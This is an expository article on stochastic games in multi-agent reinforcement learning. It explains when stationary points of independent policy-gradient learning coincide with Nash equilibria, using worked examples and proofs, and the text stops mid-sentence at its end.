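# Are the Stationary Points of Independent Policy-Gradient Learning in General-Sum Stochastic Games Nash Equilibria?

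## Stochastic games, Nash equilibria and stationary points

A stochastic game models several decision-makers in a shared, changing environment, where their joint actions determine what each of them earns now and which situation they all face next. It is the standard model in multi-agent reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn by trial and error alongside one another. Independent policy gradient, or gradient play, is among the simplest ways for such agents to learn. Each agent repeatedly makes a small change to its own action probabilities in the direction that raises its long-run reward fastest, treating the other agents as part of the environment. In a general-sum game, the agents' rewards may conflict, coincide or do some of both, so there need not be a common score that they all increase. If learning nevertheless settles at a stationary point, where no agent's gradient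 indicates a change, is that point a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could gain by changing only its own behaviour, however large the change?

A stationary point of independent policy-gradient learning is a Nash equilibrium if the environment has finitely many states, every agent observes the state, each agent sets its action probabilities separately in every state, and play visits every state. If one of these conditions fails, the agents can settle at a point where one of them would gain by making a larger change to its own policy. In general, the agents need not settle at all, even when the conditions hold.

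### The game and its policies

Lloyd Shapley defined stochastic games in 1953. According to *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015), they were the first general dynamic model of a game.

A discounted stochastic game has n agents, a finite set of states and a finite set of actions for each agent. At each time step, all agents observe the current state s and choose their actions simultaneously. The state and the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) determine agent i's reward rᵢ(s, a) and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. The initial state is drawn from a distribution ρ. A reward received t steps later is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ satisfies 0 ≤ γ < 1. Some papers, such as *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022), replace discounting with a game that may stop after any step. If the stopping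 probability is constant, the two are equivalent in expectation. For example, a discount factor of 0.9 gives the same expected total reward as a 10% chance that each step is the last.

Reinforcement learning researchers often call a stochastic game a Markov game. As Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a stochastic game with a single agent is a Markov decision process, the basic model of reinforcement learning, and one with a single state is a repeated game.

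The shared-resource game illustrates the definitions. Two players draw on a resource that starts in good condition (state G). Each player chooses to hold back (C) or take more (D).

| Player 1, player 2 | Reward of player 1 | Reward of player 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3 | 3 | G |
| C, D | 0 | 4 | ruined |
| D, C | 4 | 0 | ruined |
| D, D | 1 | 1 | ruined |

In the ruined state, both players always receive 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. In G, a player who switches from C to D immediately gains 1, whichever action the other player takes, and lowers the other player's payoff by 3. A single round is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. The table also shows that one defection by either player destroys the resource permanently.

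Work on cooperation often uses games of this kind. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) uses a similar game, a prisoner's dilemma in which any defection moves play to a degraded state where payoffs are zero. The two-state game in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) is more forgiving, since mutual cooperation in the poorer state returns play to the richer one.

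An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A time-independent policy πᵢ assigns a probability πᵢ(aᵢ | s) to each of agent i's actions in each state. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on the time or earlier play. Most papers call this a "stationary policy", but that name is easy to confuse with stationary points. A policy profile π = (π₁, …, πₙ) contains one policy per agent, and π₋ᵢ denotes the policies of all agents except i. The agents randomise independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities.

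In the direct parameterisation, each agent learns these probabilities directly. The only constraints are that in each state they are non-negative and sum to one. Πᵢ is the set of all policies of agent i that satisfy these constraints. Any weighted average of two policies in Πᵢ is also in Πᵢ, so an agent can move in a straight line from one policy towards another in arbitrarily small steps.

### Values, advantages and visitation

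The value of a state for agent i is the expected discounted sum of its rewards when play starts there and everyone follows the profile π:

Vᵢ(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) | s₀ = s ]

Averaging over the starting state gives the agent's return, Jᵢ(π) = Σₛ ρ(s) Vᵢ(s). This is the number that agent i tries to raise.

In the shared-resource game play starts in G, and nothing the players do in the ruined state matters, so each player's policy comes down to one number. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities with which the players choose C in G. Player 1's expected reward in one round is

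3p₁p₂ + 0·p₁(1 − p₂) + 4(1 − p₁)p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 1 − p₁ + 3p₂.

The terms in p₁p₂ cancel because defecting brings the same gain of 1 against either action. Play remains in G with probability p₁p₂, and from there the whole situation repeats itself one step later. Otherwise the future is worth nothing. So the value V₁ of G for player 1 satisfies V₁ = 1 − p₁ + 3p₂ + 0.9 p₁p₂ V₁, and solving for V₁ gives

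V₁ = (1 − p₁ + 3p₂) / (1 − 0.9 p₁p₂).

If both players always cooperate, this is 3/0.1 = 30. If both always defect, it is 1, because each player receives a reward of 1 in one round and 0 in every other round.

Next comes the worth of a single action. The ordinary Q-function Qᵢ(s, a) is agent i's expected discounted return if the joint action a occurs in s and everyone follows π afterwards. An agent controls only its own part of the joint action, so the useful quantity averages over what the others may do:

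Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over the others' joint actions a₋ᵢ. This is the averaged Q-function. Subtracting the value of the state gives the averaged advantage, Āᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) − Vᵢ(s), which measures what agent i gains or loses if it takes aᵢ once in s and then returns to its policy. Weighted by the agent's own action probabilities, the averaged advantages in a state always sum to zero.

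If p₁ = p₂ = ½ in the shared-resource game, the value formula gives V₁ = 2/0.775, about 2.58. Choosing C once gives player 1 an expected 1.5 now and a one-half chance of staying in G, so Q̄₁(G, C) = 1.5 + 0.9 × ½ × 2.58, about 2.66. Choosing D once gives 2.5 now and nothing later. The averaged advantages are about +0.08 for C and −0.08 for D, so their mean under the fifty-fifty policy is zero.

These averaged quantities also give a precise meaning to "treating the others as part of the environment". *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) shows that when π₋ᵢ is fixed and the rewards and transition probabilities are averaged over the others' actions, agent i faces an ordinary Markov decision process with Q-function Q̄ᵢ. Garrido-Merchán stresses that this description is exact while the other agents' policies stay fixed but false while all the agents are learning at once. It is still the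 right description for judging a stationary point, because no agent's policy changes there. Simultaneous learning affects whether the agents ever reach such a point.

One last quantity records where play spends its time. The discounted visitation of a state s under π is

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s),

with the starting state drawn from ρ. The factor 1 − γ makes the visitations of all states sum to one, so d(s) is a share of discounted time. In the shared-resource game the chance that play is still in G after t steps is (p₁p₂)ᵗ, and therefore d(G) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9 p₁p₂). It ranges from 0.1, when the first round always ruins the resource, to 1, when both players always cooperate. Player 1's value is just the expected reward per round, 1 − p₁ + 3p₂, times the expected discounted number of rounds in G, d(G)/0.1. Player 1's own choice enters both factors.

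### Equilibrium from one start or from every start

A profile π is a Nash equilibrium from the initial distribution ρ if, for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′ in Πᵢ,

Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Jᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ).

The definition compares the agent's policy with every permitted alternative, not just nearby ones, while the other agents' policies stay fixed. Leaving out more complex deviations, such as policies that depend on the history of play, makes no difference because, against fixed time-independent opponents, agent i faces a Markov decision process, in which some time-independent policy does as well as any other policy.

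The restriction to time-independent policies affects which equilibria exist. Garrido-Merchán notes that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma such policies can sustain only mutual defection. With one bit of memory, the players can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect for ever after the first betrayal, provided that the discount factor is high enough (at least ½ for the payoffs in Garrido-Merchán's example). In the shared-resource game, the state replaces that memory. Once someone has defected, the game is in the ruined state, so a policy that depends only on the state can act differently after a defection.

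A Nash equilibrium from ρ may prescribe suboptimal behaviour in states that play never reaches. Suppose an agent can stay outside a room and earn 1 per step, or enter the room and from then on choose to earn either 0 or ½ at each step. If play starts outside, the policy "stay outside, and choose 0 if ever inside" is optimal, even though choosing ½ would be better inside. A Markov perfect equilibrium rules this out because it is a profile of time-independent policies that is a Nash equilibrium from every starting state. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) gives a practical reason to prefer it. Disturbances can push a system into states that were very unlikely at the outset, for example by knocking a robot off its planned path, and an equilibrium defined only from the initial distribution need not prescribe sensible behaviour there. Some papers, including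 *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022), call the same concept a "perfect Nash equilibrium".

The two concepts coincide when ρ gives every state positive probability. When the other agents' policies are fixed, agent i has a single policy that is best from every starting state. Its maximum gain from deviating under ρ is therefore the ρ-weighted average of its maximum gains from the individual states. These gains are nonnegative, so their average is zero only if they are all zero.

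The question about stationary points matters only if such equilibria exist. *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game* (Fink, 1964) proves that every discounted stochastic game with finitely many agents, states and actions has an equilibrium in time-independent policies, though these policies may need to randomise. Fink requires every agent to play optimally in every state, so the equilibrium is Markov perfect, which is stronger than a Nash equilibrium from one starting state. The paper uses costs where later work uses rewards. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) credits the result jointly to Fink and Takahashi.

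The theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but it gives no method for agents who know little about each other to find one. Gradient learning might provide such a method.

### The learning rule and its resting points

Gradient play starts from some profile π⁽⁰⁾. At every round t each agent computes the gradient of its own return with respect to its own policy, takes a step of size η > 0 along it, and projects the result back onto the permitted set:

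πᵢ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Proj( πᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ + η ∇ᵢJᵢ(π⁽ᵗ⁾) ).

Here ∇ᵢ means the derivative with respect to agent i's own probabilities only, and Proj returns the closest policy in Πᵢ. The projection is needed because a gradient step usually produces numbers that are not valid probabilities. In a state with two actions, the policy is a single number between 0 and 1, and the projection sets it to the nearer endpoint if a step takes it outside that range.

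All agents update at once, and each follows the gradient of a different function. An agent can do this without knowing the others' rewards or policies. *Introduction to Stochastic Games and Multi-Agent RL* (Barakat, 2025) describes an independent learning protocol in which each agent sees the state, its own action and its own reward, and estimates its gradient from sampled play. These estimates are noisy, but the question about stationary points concerns the exact gradients.

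A profile π is a stationary point if, for every agent i and every permitted policy πᵢ′,

(πᵢ′ − πᵢ) · ∇ᵢJᵢ(π) ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is the rate at which agent i's return changes when it starts to move from πᵢ in a straight line towards πᵢ′. The inequality therefore requires that no permitted direction increases the return to first order. The gradient need not be zero, because the policies are constrained. For a single probability p, the slope must be zero when p is strictly between 0 and 1, must not be positive at p = 0, and must not be negative at p = 1. An agent that chooses C with certainty can satisfy the condition even if its return would rise for p above 1, since no such policy exists. The stationary points are exactly the profiles that the update leaves unchanged, for any step size.

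### Equilibria are stationary, but the converse is doubtful

Every Nash equilibrium is a stationary point. Suppose an equilibrium π were not stationary. Then for some agent i and some policy πᵢ′, the agent's return would change at a positive rate c as it moved from πᵢ toward πᵢ′. Let the agent move a small fraction ε of the way. It can do this because Πᵢ contains the line segment between the two policies. Its return would change by εc plus an error that shrinks faster than ε. For small enough ε this would be a gain, so π would not be an equilibrium.

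The converse, that every stationary point is a Nash equilibrium, needs a further condition. At a stationary point, no agent can gain to first order from a small change to its own policy, while at an equilibrium, no agent can gain from any change to its own policy. The two requirements agree if each agent's return is concave in its own policy. A concave function lies on or below its tangents, so if no direction increases the return to first order, no policy further along that direction can do better. Finite single-round games meet this condition because an agent's expected payoff is linear in its own action probabilities.

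In a stochastic game, a player's return can fail to be concave in its own policy because decisions are made over time, not because there are opponents. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that this can happen even for one agent in a Markov decision process. Suppose a prize lies behind two doors in a row, and the agent opens the first with probability x and the second with probability y. Its expected prize is proportional to xy. As x and y rise together from 0 to 1, the expected prize grows as the square of their common value, so it is not concave.

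The shared-resource game shows the same effect. Let player 2 always cooperate, so p₂ = 1. Then

V₁ = (4 − p₁) / (1 − 0.9p₁).

The first derivative of player 1's return with respect to p₁ is 2.6 / (1 − 0.9p₁)², and the second is 4.68 / (1 − 0.9p₁)³. The second derivative is positive for every p₁ from 0 to 1, so the return is strictly convex in player 1's own policy. The return is 4 at p₁ = 0, about 6.4 at p₁ = ½, and 30 at p₁ = 1. If it were concave, it would be at least 17 at p₁ = ½, the average of the two ends. The return at p₁ = ½ is low because a resource that survives each round with probability ½ soon collapses. Most of the gain comes as p₁ approaches 1.

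A gradient learner maximizing a convex function can get stuck at a point that is not the maximum. Suppose a single learner maximizes (x − ¼)² for x between 0 and 1. At x = 0 the slope is −½, so any permitted move initially lowers the score, and the learner stays there with a score of 1/16, although x = 1 would give 9/16. The point x = ¼ is also stationary because the slope there is zero, yet it has the lowest score of all. One-shot games with continuous actions can have the same problem. *Gradient play in stochastic games* cites a 2020 result by Mazumdar and colleagues that even a local maximum of each agent's payoff need not be an equilibrium in such games. Barakat and colleagues also state that, in general, a stationary point need not be an equilibrium.

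Whether a stochastic game can have a suboptimal stationary point, as the quadratic does, depends on more than the sign of a second derivative. With p₂ = 1, player 1's return in the shared-resource game is convex, but its slope is positive from p₁ = 0 to p₁ = 1, so player 1's only stationary point is full cooperation, which is also its best reply. *Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that the stationary points and the Nash equilibria are the same profiles in any game where play visits every state under every profile.

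## Checking a Nash equilibrium one step at a time

At a Nash equilibrium, each agent's policy does at least as well as every alternative. There are infinitely many alternatives, but one comparison for each agent, state and action is enough to check this. With 20 states and 10 actions in each, that means 200 comparisons per agent, whereas comparing against every deterministic policy would take 10²⁰.

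A profile π of time-independent policies gives each agent i a Q-function Qᵢ. In each state s, these Q-functions define a one-shot game in which the agents choose a joint action a once and agent i receives Qᵢ(s, a). The profile is a Markov perfect equilibrium exactly when, in every state, the action probabilities π prescribes form a Nash equilibrium of that state's one-shot game.

In the one-shot game at s, agent i expects Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) from the action aᵢ. So the condition is that each agent puts probability only on actions with the highest averaged Q-value, which makes its behaviour in s a one-step best response. In terms of averaged advantages, this means

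Āᵢ(s, aᵢ) ≤ 0 for every agent i, every state s and every action aᵢ.

The two forms agree because the averaged advantages in a state sum to zero when weighted by the agent's own probabilities. If none is positive, every action the agent plays must have an advantage of zero, and no other action has a higher one. Prasad and Bhatnagar (2015), in *A Study of Gradient Descent Schemes for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, point out that the zero-sum equation alone can't identify equilibria, since every profile satisfies it. The inequality, which requires that no advantage be positive, distinguishes equilibria from other profiles.

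The one-step condition is as old as the existence theorem. Fink defines an equilibrium by requiring every player's choice in every state to minimise the sum of the current cost and the discounted expected cost from the next period on. His example is firms competing for a market, where each firm cares about the current period and, to a lesser degree, about the situation it will probably face in the next. Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, defines an equilibrium by comparing total payoffs and then derives it from the one-step condition. Filar, Schultz and colleagues (1991), in *Nonlinear programming and stationary equilibria in stochastic games*, prove that the one-step condition and equilibrium are equivalent, using an optimisation program whose minima of value zero are the equilibria. Prasad and Bhatnagar use the version of this program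 in a textbook by Filar and Vrieze.

### What a deviation gains

It is not obvious that single steps suffice. An agent might lose by changing its behaviour in one state, lose by changing it in another, and still gain by changing both. An identity known as the performance difference lemma rules this out. Let agent i switch from πᵢ to πᵢ′ while the others keep their policies. Then

Jᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d′(s) Σ πᵢ′(aᵢ | s) Āᵢ(s, aᵢ),

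where d′ is the discounted visitation under the new profile (πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) and the inner sum runs over agent i's actions. The advantages Āᵢ belong to the old profile.

To derive the identity, let s₀, s₁, s₂, … be the states and r₀, r₁, r₂, … agent i's rewards when it plays the new policy, and let V be its value function under the old profile. Consider the sum of γᵗ(γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)) over all t. Each term γᵗ⁺¹V(sₜ₊₁) cancels against the start of the next term, and what remains far out in the sum vanishes because γ < 1. Only −V(s₀) is left. Adding the discounted rewards to both sides gives

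Σₜ γᵗ rₜ − V(s₀) = Σₜ γᵗ ( rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) ).

Taking expectations turns the left-hand side into the new return minus the old one, since play starts from ρ in both cases. On the right, the other agents still draw their actions from π₋ᵢ in the state sₜ, so the expected value of rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁), given the state and agent i's action, is the averaged Q-value of that action. The expected value of each bracket is therefore the averaged advantage. Grouping the terms by state gives the lemma, where the factor 1/(1 − γ) undoes the normalisation of the visitation distribution.

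The shared-resource game provides a check of the lemma. When both players choose C with probability ½, player 1's value is 2.581 and its averaged advantage for C in G is 0.081. If player 1 switches to always choosing C, play continues after each round with probability ½, so the expected discounted number of rounds in G is 1/(1 − 0.45), or 1.818. By the lemma, the gain is 1.818 × 0.081, about 0.147. The value formula gives the new policy a value of 1.5/0.55 = 2.727, which is also 0.147 more than before.

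### Both directions of the proof

If no averaged advantage is positive, every term in the sum on the right-hand side of the lemma is a non-negative weight times a number that is at most zero. No deviation therefore has a positive gain. This holds for every initial distribution, including those that put all their weight on one state, so the profile is Markov perfect.

For the converse, suppose Āᵢ(s, aᵢ) > 0 for some action in some state s. Let agent i play aᵢ in s and keep its old policy elsewhere. In every other state, its weighted advantages still sum to zero, so only s contributes to the gain. If play starts in s, the first step alone makes d′(s) at least 1 − γ, so the gain is at least Āᵢ(s, aᵢ) and the profile is not an equilibrium from s. The same deviation gains from any other start if play reaches s. A Nash equilibrium from ρ therefore satisfies the one-step condition in every state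 that play reaches, but possibly not in the others.

The example of a prize behind two doors, from the discussion of concavity, shows why the condition has to cover all states. An agent that never opens either door gains nothing by opening only the first, since it would then stop at the second, but opening both would win the prize. Its policy violates the condition at the second door, where a single action leads to the prize.

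The lemma also covers approximate equilibria. If no averaged advantage exceeds δ, no deviation gains more than δ/(1 − γ), because the visitations sum to one. With γ = 0.9, this bound is 10δ. For the fifty-fifty profile above, the bound is about 0.81 and the largest actual gain is 0.147. Filar and colleagues prove a bound with the same factor, 1/(1 − γ), for their program.

The one-step check depends on discounting. Filar and colleagues also study agents that maximise their long-run average reward per step, and give an example with one agent and two states. In the starting state, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. Both lead to a state where the reward is 0 forever. The long-run average is 0 whatever the agent does, so choosing between the actions at random is optimal, even though one gives a higher immediate reward. The example refutes a step-by-step characterisation that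 Sobel had published for average rewards. With any discount factor below 1, choosing at random lowers the agent's expected return by ½, and so correctly fails the one-step condition.

### Deviations that depend on the past

The derivation of the lemma also works if an agent deviates to a rule that depends on time or history, such as defecting only in every seventh round or changing its behaviour after a particular sequence of events. After any history that ends in the state s, the other agents draw their actions from π₋ᵢ(· | s), and the next state depends only on s and the joint action. So if the rule selects the action aᵢ, the expected value of the bracket is still Āᵢ(s, aᵢ). The total gain is then the expected discounted sum of the averaged advantages along the path of play, which cannot be positive if no averaged advantage is positive.

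Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, reaches the same conclusion using the Markov decision process that agent i faces when the other agents' policies are fixed. The one-step condition is the Bellman equation of this process, in which the value of each state equals the maximum, over the agent's actions, of the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. A policy whose values satisfy this equation is optimal among all policies, with or without memory.

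The argument requires the other agents to have no memory of their own. Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 to a lone defector against 0 for the cooperator. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, repeating the agent's previous action. The agent's action now affects the opponent's next move, but the game's only state doesn't record the last round. Garrido-Merchán restores the method by making the opponent's next move the state, which gives an ordinary Markov decision process with two states. With a discount factor of 0.6, permanent cooperation is worth 3/0.4 = 7.5. Defecting once and then cooperating again gives 5, then 0, then a continuation worth 7.5 from the third round on, for a discounted total of 5 + 0.36 × 7.5 = 7.7. The one-step condition fails, so permanent cooperation is not a best reply. Garrido-Merchán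 computes the best reply, which alternates between defection and cooperation and is worth about 7.81.

### The three equilibria of the shared-resource game

A one-step best response maximises the Q-value, not the immediate reward. In the shared-resource game, immediate rewards always favour defection, but the Q-values also include the discounted value of staying in G, which depends on how the players behave there. If both always cooperate, G has a value of 30. Cooperating against a cooperator then gives 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30, while defecting gives 4 and ruins the resource.

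The following table gives player 1's payoffs in the one-shot game at G, first using only immediate rewards and then using the Q-values of three profiles. Each pair lists player 1's action first.

| Source of the payoffs | Value of G | C, C | C, D | D, C | D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rewards only | – | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Both always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Both always defect | 1 | 3.9 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
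| Both cooperate with probability 0.464 | 2.39 | 5.15 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Only the payoff for mutual cooperation changes, since only mutual cooperation keeps play in G. That payoff exceeds the temptation payoff of 4 when G is worth more than about 1.11. If both players always defect, G is worth 1, so the one-shot game is still a prisoner's dilemma and each player does best by defecting. Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium, and so is mutual cooperation.

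To find all the equilibria, compare player 1's two averaged Q-values. Cooperating gives up 1 now and, with probability p₂, keeps play in G, which is worth 0.9V₁ today. The difference is therefore

Q̄₁(G, C) − Q̄₁(G, D) = 0.9 p₂V₁ − 1 = (2.7p₂² + 0.9p₂ − 1) / (1 − 0.9p₁p₂),

where the last step inserts the formula for V₁. The denominator is always positive, and the numerator does not contain p₁. So player 1's best reply depends on p₂ alone: it is C if p₂ is above about 0.464, the positive root of the numerator, and D if p₂ is below it. At the root itself, both actions are equally good. The game is symmetric, so the same rule holds for player 2.

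These rules leave three possible equilibria. If player 1 always cooperates, player 2's best reply is to always cooperate, and vice versa, so this is an equilibrium with a value of 30. If player 1 always defects, player 2 must too, and the value is 1. If player 1 randomises, p₂ must equal 0.464, so player 2 also randomises, which requires p₁ = 0.464. The value is then 1 + 3 × 0.464, about 2.39.

In the randomised equilibrium, neither player has any reason to keep to exactly 0.464. If player 2 plays 0.464, every value of p₁ gives player 1 the same return. More generally, *Nonzero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Rogers, 1969) proves that, against a fixed opponent, any mixture of optimal deterministic policies is optimal, and an optimal randomised policy never mixes in a suboptimal one. In such an equilibrium, each player's probabilities are those that make the other player indifferent.

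The payoffs in the one-shot game must be computed from the profile being checked. For example, the one-shot game built from mutual cooperation has a randomised equilibrium in which each player cooperates with probability 1/27, but this is not an equilibrium of the stochastic game. If the players behaved this way, the value of G would be about 1.08 instead of 30, and the averaged Q-value would be 0.15 for cooperation and 1.11 for defection.

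### Why Q-values do not reveal the equilibrium

The one-step condition can check a given profile but not find one, because the Q-values depend on the profile and the profile must satisfy the condition under those Q-values. Even the Q-values of an equilibrium do not, in general, determine its policies. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) proves this by constructing games that have the same equilibrium Q-function but different equilibria, where each game has only one equilibrium in time-independent policies.

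The main example has two states. Only player 1 has a choice in state 1, and only player 2 has a choice in state 2. "Keep" leaves play in the current state, and "send" moves it to the other. The discount factor is 3/4. *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games* (Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich, 2005) gives a family of altered games in which player 1's rewards for two of the moves rise by the same amount. The table includes the altered game in which that amount is 1.

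| State and choice | Player 1's reward | Player 1's reward, altered game | Player 2's reward (both games) | Q-value, player 1 | Q-value, player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, player 1 keeps | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| State 1, player 1 sends | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| State 2, player 2 keeps | 3 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| State 2, player 2 sends | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The original game has no equilibrium in deterministic policies. If player 2 keeps, player 1 prefers to send, since sending is worth 9 (a reward of 3 at every step from the next one on) and keeping is worth 4. If player 1 sends, player 2 prefers to send too, which gives it a reward of 3 at every second step. Player 1 then prefers to keep, because sending never gives it any reward. If player 1 keeps, player 2 prefers to keep too, and player 1 again prefers to send. So at least one player must randomise in any equilibrium, even though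 the players never move at the same time and both see everything.

If both players randomise in equilibrium, player 1 must be indifferent between keeping and sending in state 1. Keeping for ever is worth 1/(1 − ¾) = 4, so state 1 is worth 4 to player 1. Sending gives a reward of 0 plus ¾ of the value of state 2, and it must also be worth 4, so state 2 must be worth 16/3 to player 1. In state 2, player 1 gets 7 if player 2 keeps and 3 if player 2 sends, which averages to 16/3 if player 2 sends with probability 5/12. The same reasoning for player 2 shows that player 1 sends with probability 2/3. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that this is the only equilibrium in time-independent policies.

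In the altered game, player 1 gets an immediate reward of 1 for sending, so state 2 now has to be worth only 4 to player 1 to keep it indifferent. The higher reward in state 2 exactly offsets this lower value in the Q-values, which are still 7 and 3. But they must now average to 4, so player 2 has to send with probability 3/4 instead of 5/12. Player 1's probability stays at 2/3 because player 2's rewards have not changed.

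Each game thus has a single equilibrium, and the two equilibria have the same eight Q-values but different policies for player 2. A method that chooses policies from the Q-values alone must give the same answer for both games, so it is wrong in at least one. In each one-shot game the Q-values leave the choosing player indifferent, so they are compatible with any probability of sending. Finding the right probability requires the state values or the rewards themselves. Zinkevich and colleagues remark that a method that also kept the state values might avoid the problem, but they knew of none that did.

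The result matters for value iteration, the classic way of solving a Markov decision process, which starts from a guess of the state values, computes Q-values from it, takes the best Q-value in each state as the new value, and repeats. The natural extension to general-sum games replaces the best Q-value with the payoffs of an equilibrium of the one-shot game. On the original game above, starting from values of zero, this extension never converges to the equilibrium values, whichever rule selects among the one-shot equilibria. Zinkevich and colleagues also tested eight variants on random games. In 26% of the games with 10 states and 3 actions per player, none of the variants converged to a time-independent equilibrium.

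Garrido-Merchán adds two obstacles. A one-shot game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and all the agents would have to select the same one. Even with an agreed selection rule, the update need not bring the values closer together each round, the property that makes value iteration converge for a single agent. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove that a learning version of the method converges, but only under restrictions on the one-shot games that arise during learning. These restrictions are sufficient but not always necessary. The one-shot games in both of their test environments violated them, yet learning still converged every time in the first environment.

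These difficulties don't arise in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Every equilibrium gives a state the same value, so the Q-values are the same too. Song, Lee and Yang (2023) explain in *Can We Find Nash Equilibria at a Linear Rate in Markov Games?* that one can therefore solve the one-shot game in each state separately, and that any combination of the solutions is an equilibrium of the whole game.

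Gradient play avoids the problem in the two-state example in a different way. Each agent maintains a policy directly instead of recovering one from Q-values. It uses the averaged Q-values, which appear in the policy gradient formula, only to decide which direction to move that policy.

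## Why stationary points are Nash equilibria when every state is visited

In gradient play, the derivative for an action probability is the averaged Q-value of the action times the discounted visitation of the state, divided by 1 − γ. If no permitted change offers a first-order improvement, the policy must satisfy the one-step condition in every state that play visits. This is the core of a theorem with four assumptions:

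- The game has finitely many agents, states and actions, and a discount factor below 1.
- Every agent observes the current state.
- Each agent uses the direct parameterisation, so it can change its action probabilities in one state without affecting those in another.
- The coverage condition holds: every state has positive discounted visitation under every policy profile.

Under these assumptions, a policy profile is a stationary point of independent policy gradient if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium. *Gradient play in stochastic games* proves the theorem in this form. It holds for any rewards, whether the agents are rivals, partners or a mixture of both, and does not require any agent's return to be concave.

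The easiest way to guarantee coverage is to give every state a positive starting probability. If ρ(s) > 0, the first step alone contributes (1 − γ)ρ(s) to the visitation of s, whatever the agents do. The shared-resource game always starts in G, so if both players always cooperate, play never reaches the ruined state and coverage fails. This is harmless because the players' actions in the ruined state don't affect their rewards, so every averaged advantage there is zero. Their choices matter only in G, which always has a visitation of at least 0.1.

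### The policy gradient formula

To derive the formula, fix the other agents' policies and let ∂ stand for the derivative with respect to agent i's probability of one action b in one state x. The value of a state is the average of its Q-values under the agent's own policy:

Vᵢ(s) = Σ πᵢ(aᵢ | s) Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ).

A higher probability of b in x changes this value in two ways. In x itself, b gets more weight, which adds Q̄ᵢ(x, b). The Q-values also change, in x and elsewhere, because they include the discounted value of the next state. The averaged immediate rewards and transition probabilities do not depend on agent i's policy, so they contribute nothing. The result is

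∂Vᵢ(s) = [s = x] Q̄ᵢ(x, b) + γ Σ P^π(s′ | s) ∂Vᵢ(s′),

where [s = x] is 1 if s is the state x and 0 otherwise, the sum runs over next states s′, and P^π(s′ | s) is the probability of moving from s to s′ when everyone follows π.

An ordinary value function satisfies an equation of the same form, with the expected immediate reward as its first term. So ∂Vᵢ(s) is the value of a process that starts in s, pays Q̄ᵢ(x, b) on every visit to x and pays nothing elsewhere. This value is Q̄ᵢ(x, b) times the expected discounted number of visits to x. Averaging over the starting state turns the number of visits into d(x)/(1 − γ), which gives

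∂Jᵢ / ∂πᵢ(aᵢ | s) = d(s) Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) / (1 − γ).

Agarwal and colleagues give this formula for one agent, with the ordinary Q-value. *Gradient play in stochastic games* extends it to several agents by averaging the Q-value over the other agents' actions.

An agent's action probabilities in each state must sum to one, so any permitted change to them sums to zero. Adding the same constant to all the derivatives in a state therefore doesn't alter the first-order effect of such a change on the agent's return. In each state, the averaged Q-value Q̄ᵢ and the averaged advantage Āᵢ differ only by the constant Vᵢ(s), so Āᵢ can replace Q̄ᵢ when calculating this effect.

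The shared-resource game illustrates the formula. When both players cooperate with probability ½, the expected discounted number of rounds in G is 1/0.775, or 1.290. Player 1's averaged Q-values are 2.661 for cooperating and 2.5 for defecting, and multiplying them by 1.290 gives derivatives of 3.434 and 3.226. Because raising the probability of cooperation lowers that of defection by the same amount, the slope of player 1's return is the difference, 0.208.

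### One condition for each state

Now let agent i start to move from πᵢ towards another policy πᵢ′. By the formula, its return changes at the rate

(πᵢ′ − πᵢ) · ∇ᵢJᵢ(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d(s) Σ πᵢ′(aᵢ | s) Āᵢ(s, aᵢ).

The old policy πᵢ has dropped out of the inner sum because its own weighted advantages are zero in every state.

At a stationary point this rate is at most zero for every πᵢ′. The agent can choose πᵢ′ separately in each state, so the highest rate comes from putting all the probability in each state on an action with the largest advantage:

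best first-order gain = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d(s) maxₐ Āᵢ(s, a).

The largest advantage in a state is never negative, since the advantages there average to zero. The terms of the sum therefore cannot cancel, and the sum is zero only if every term is zero. So a profile is a stationary point exactly when, for every agent i and every state s,

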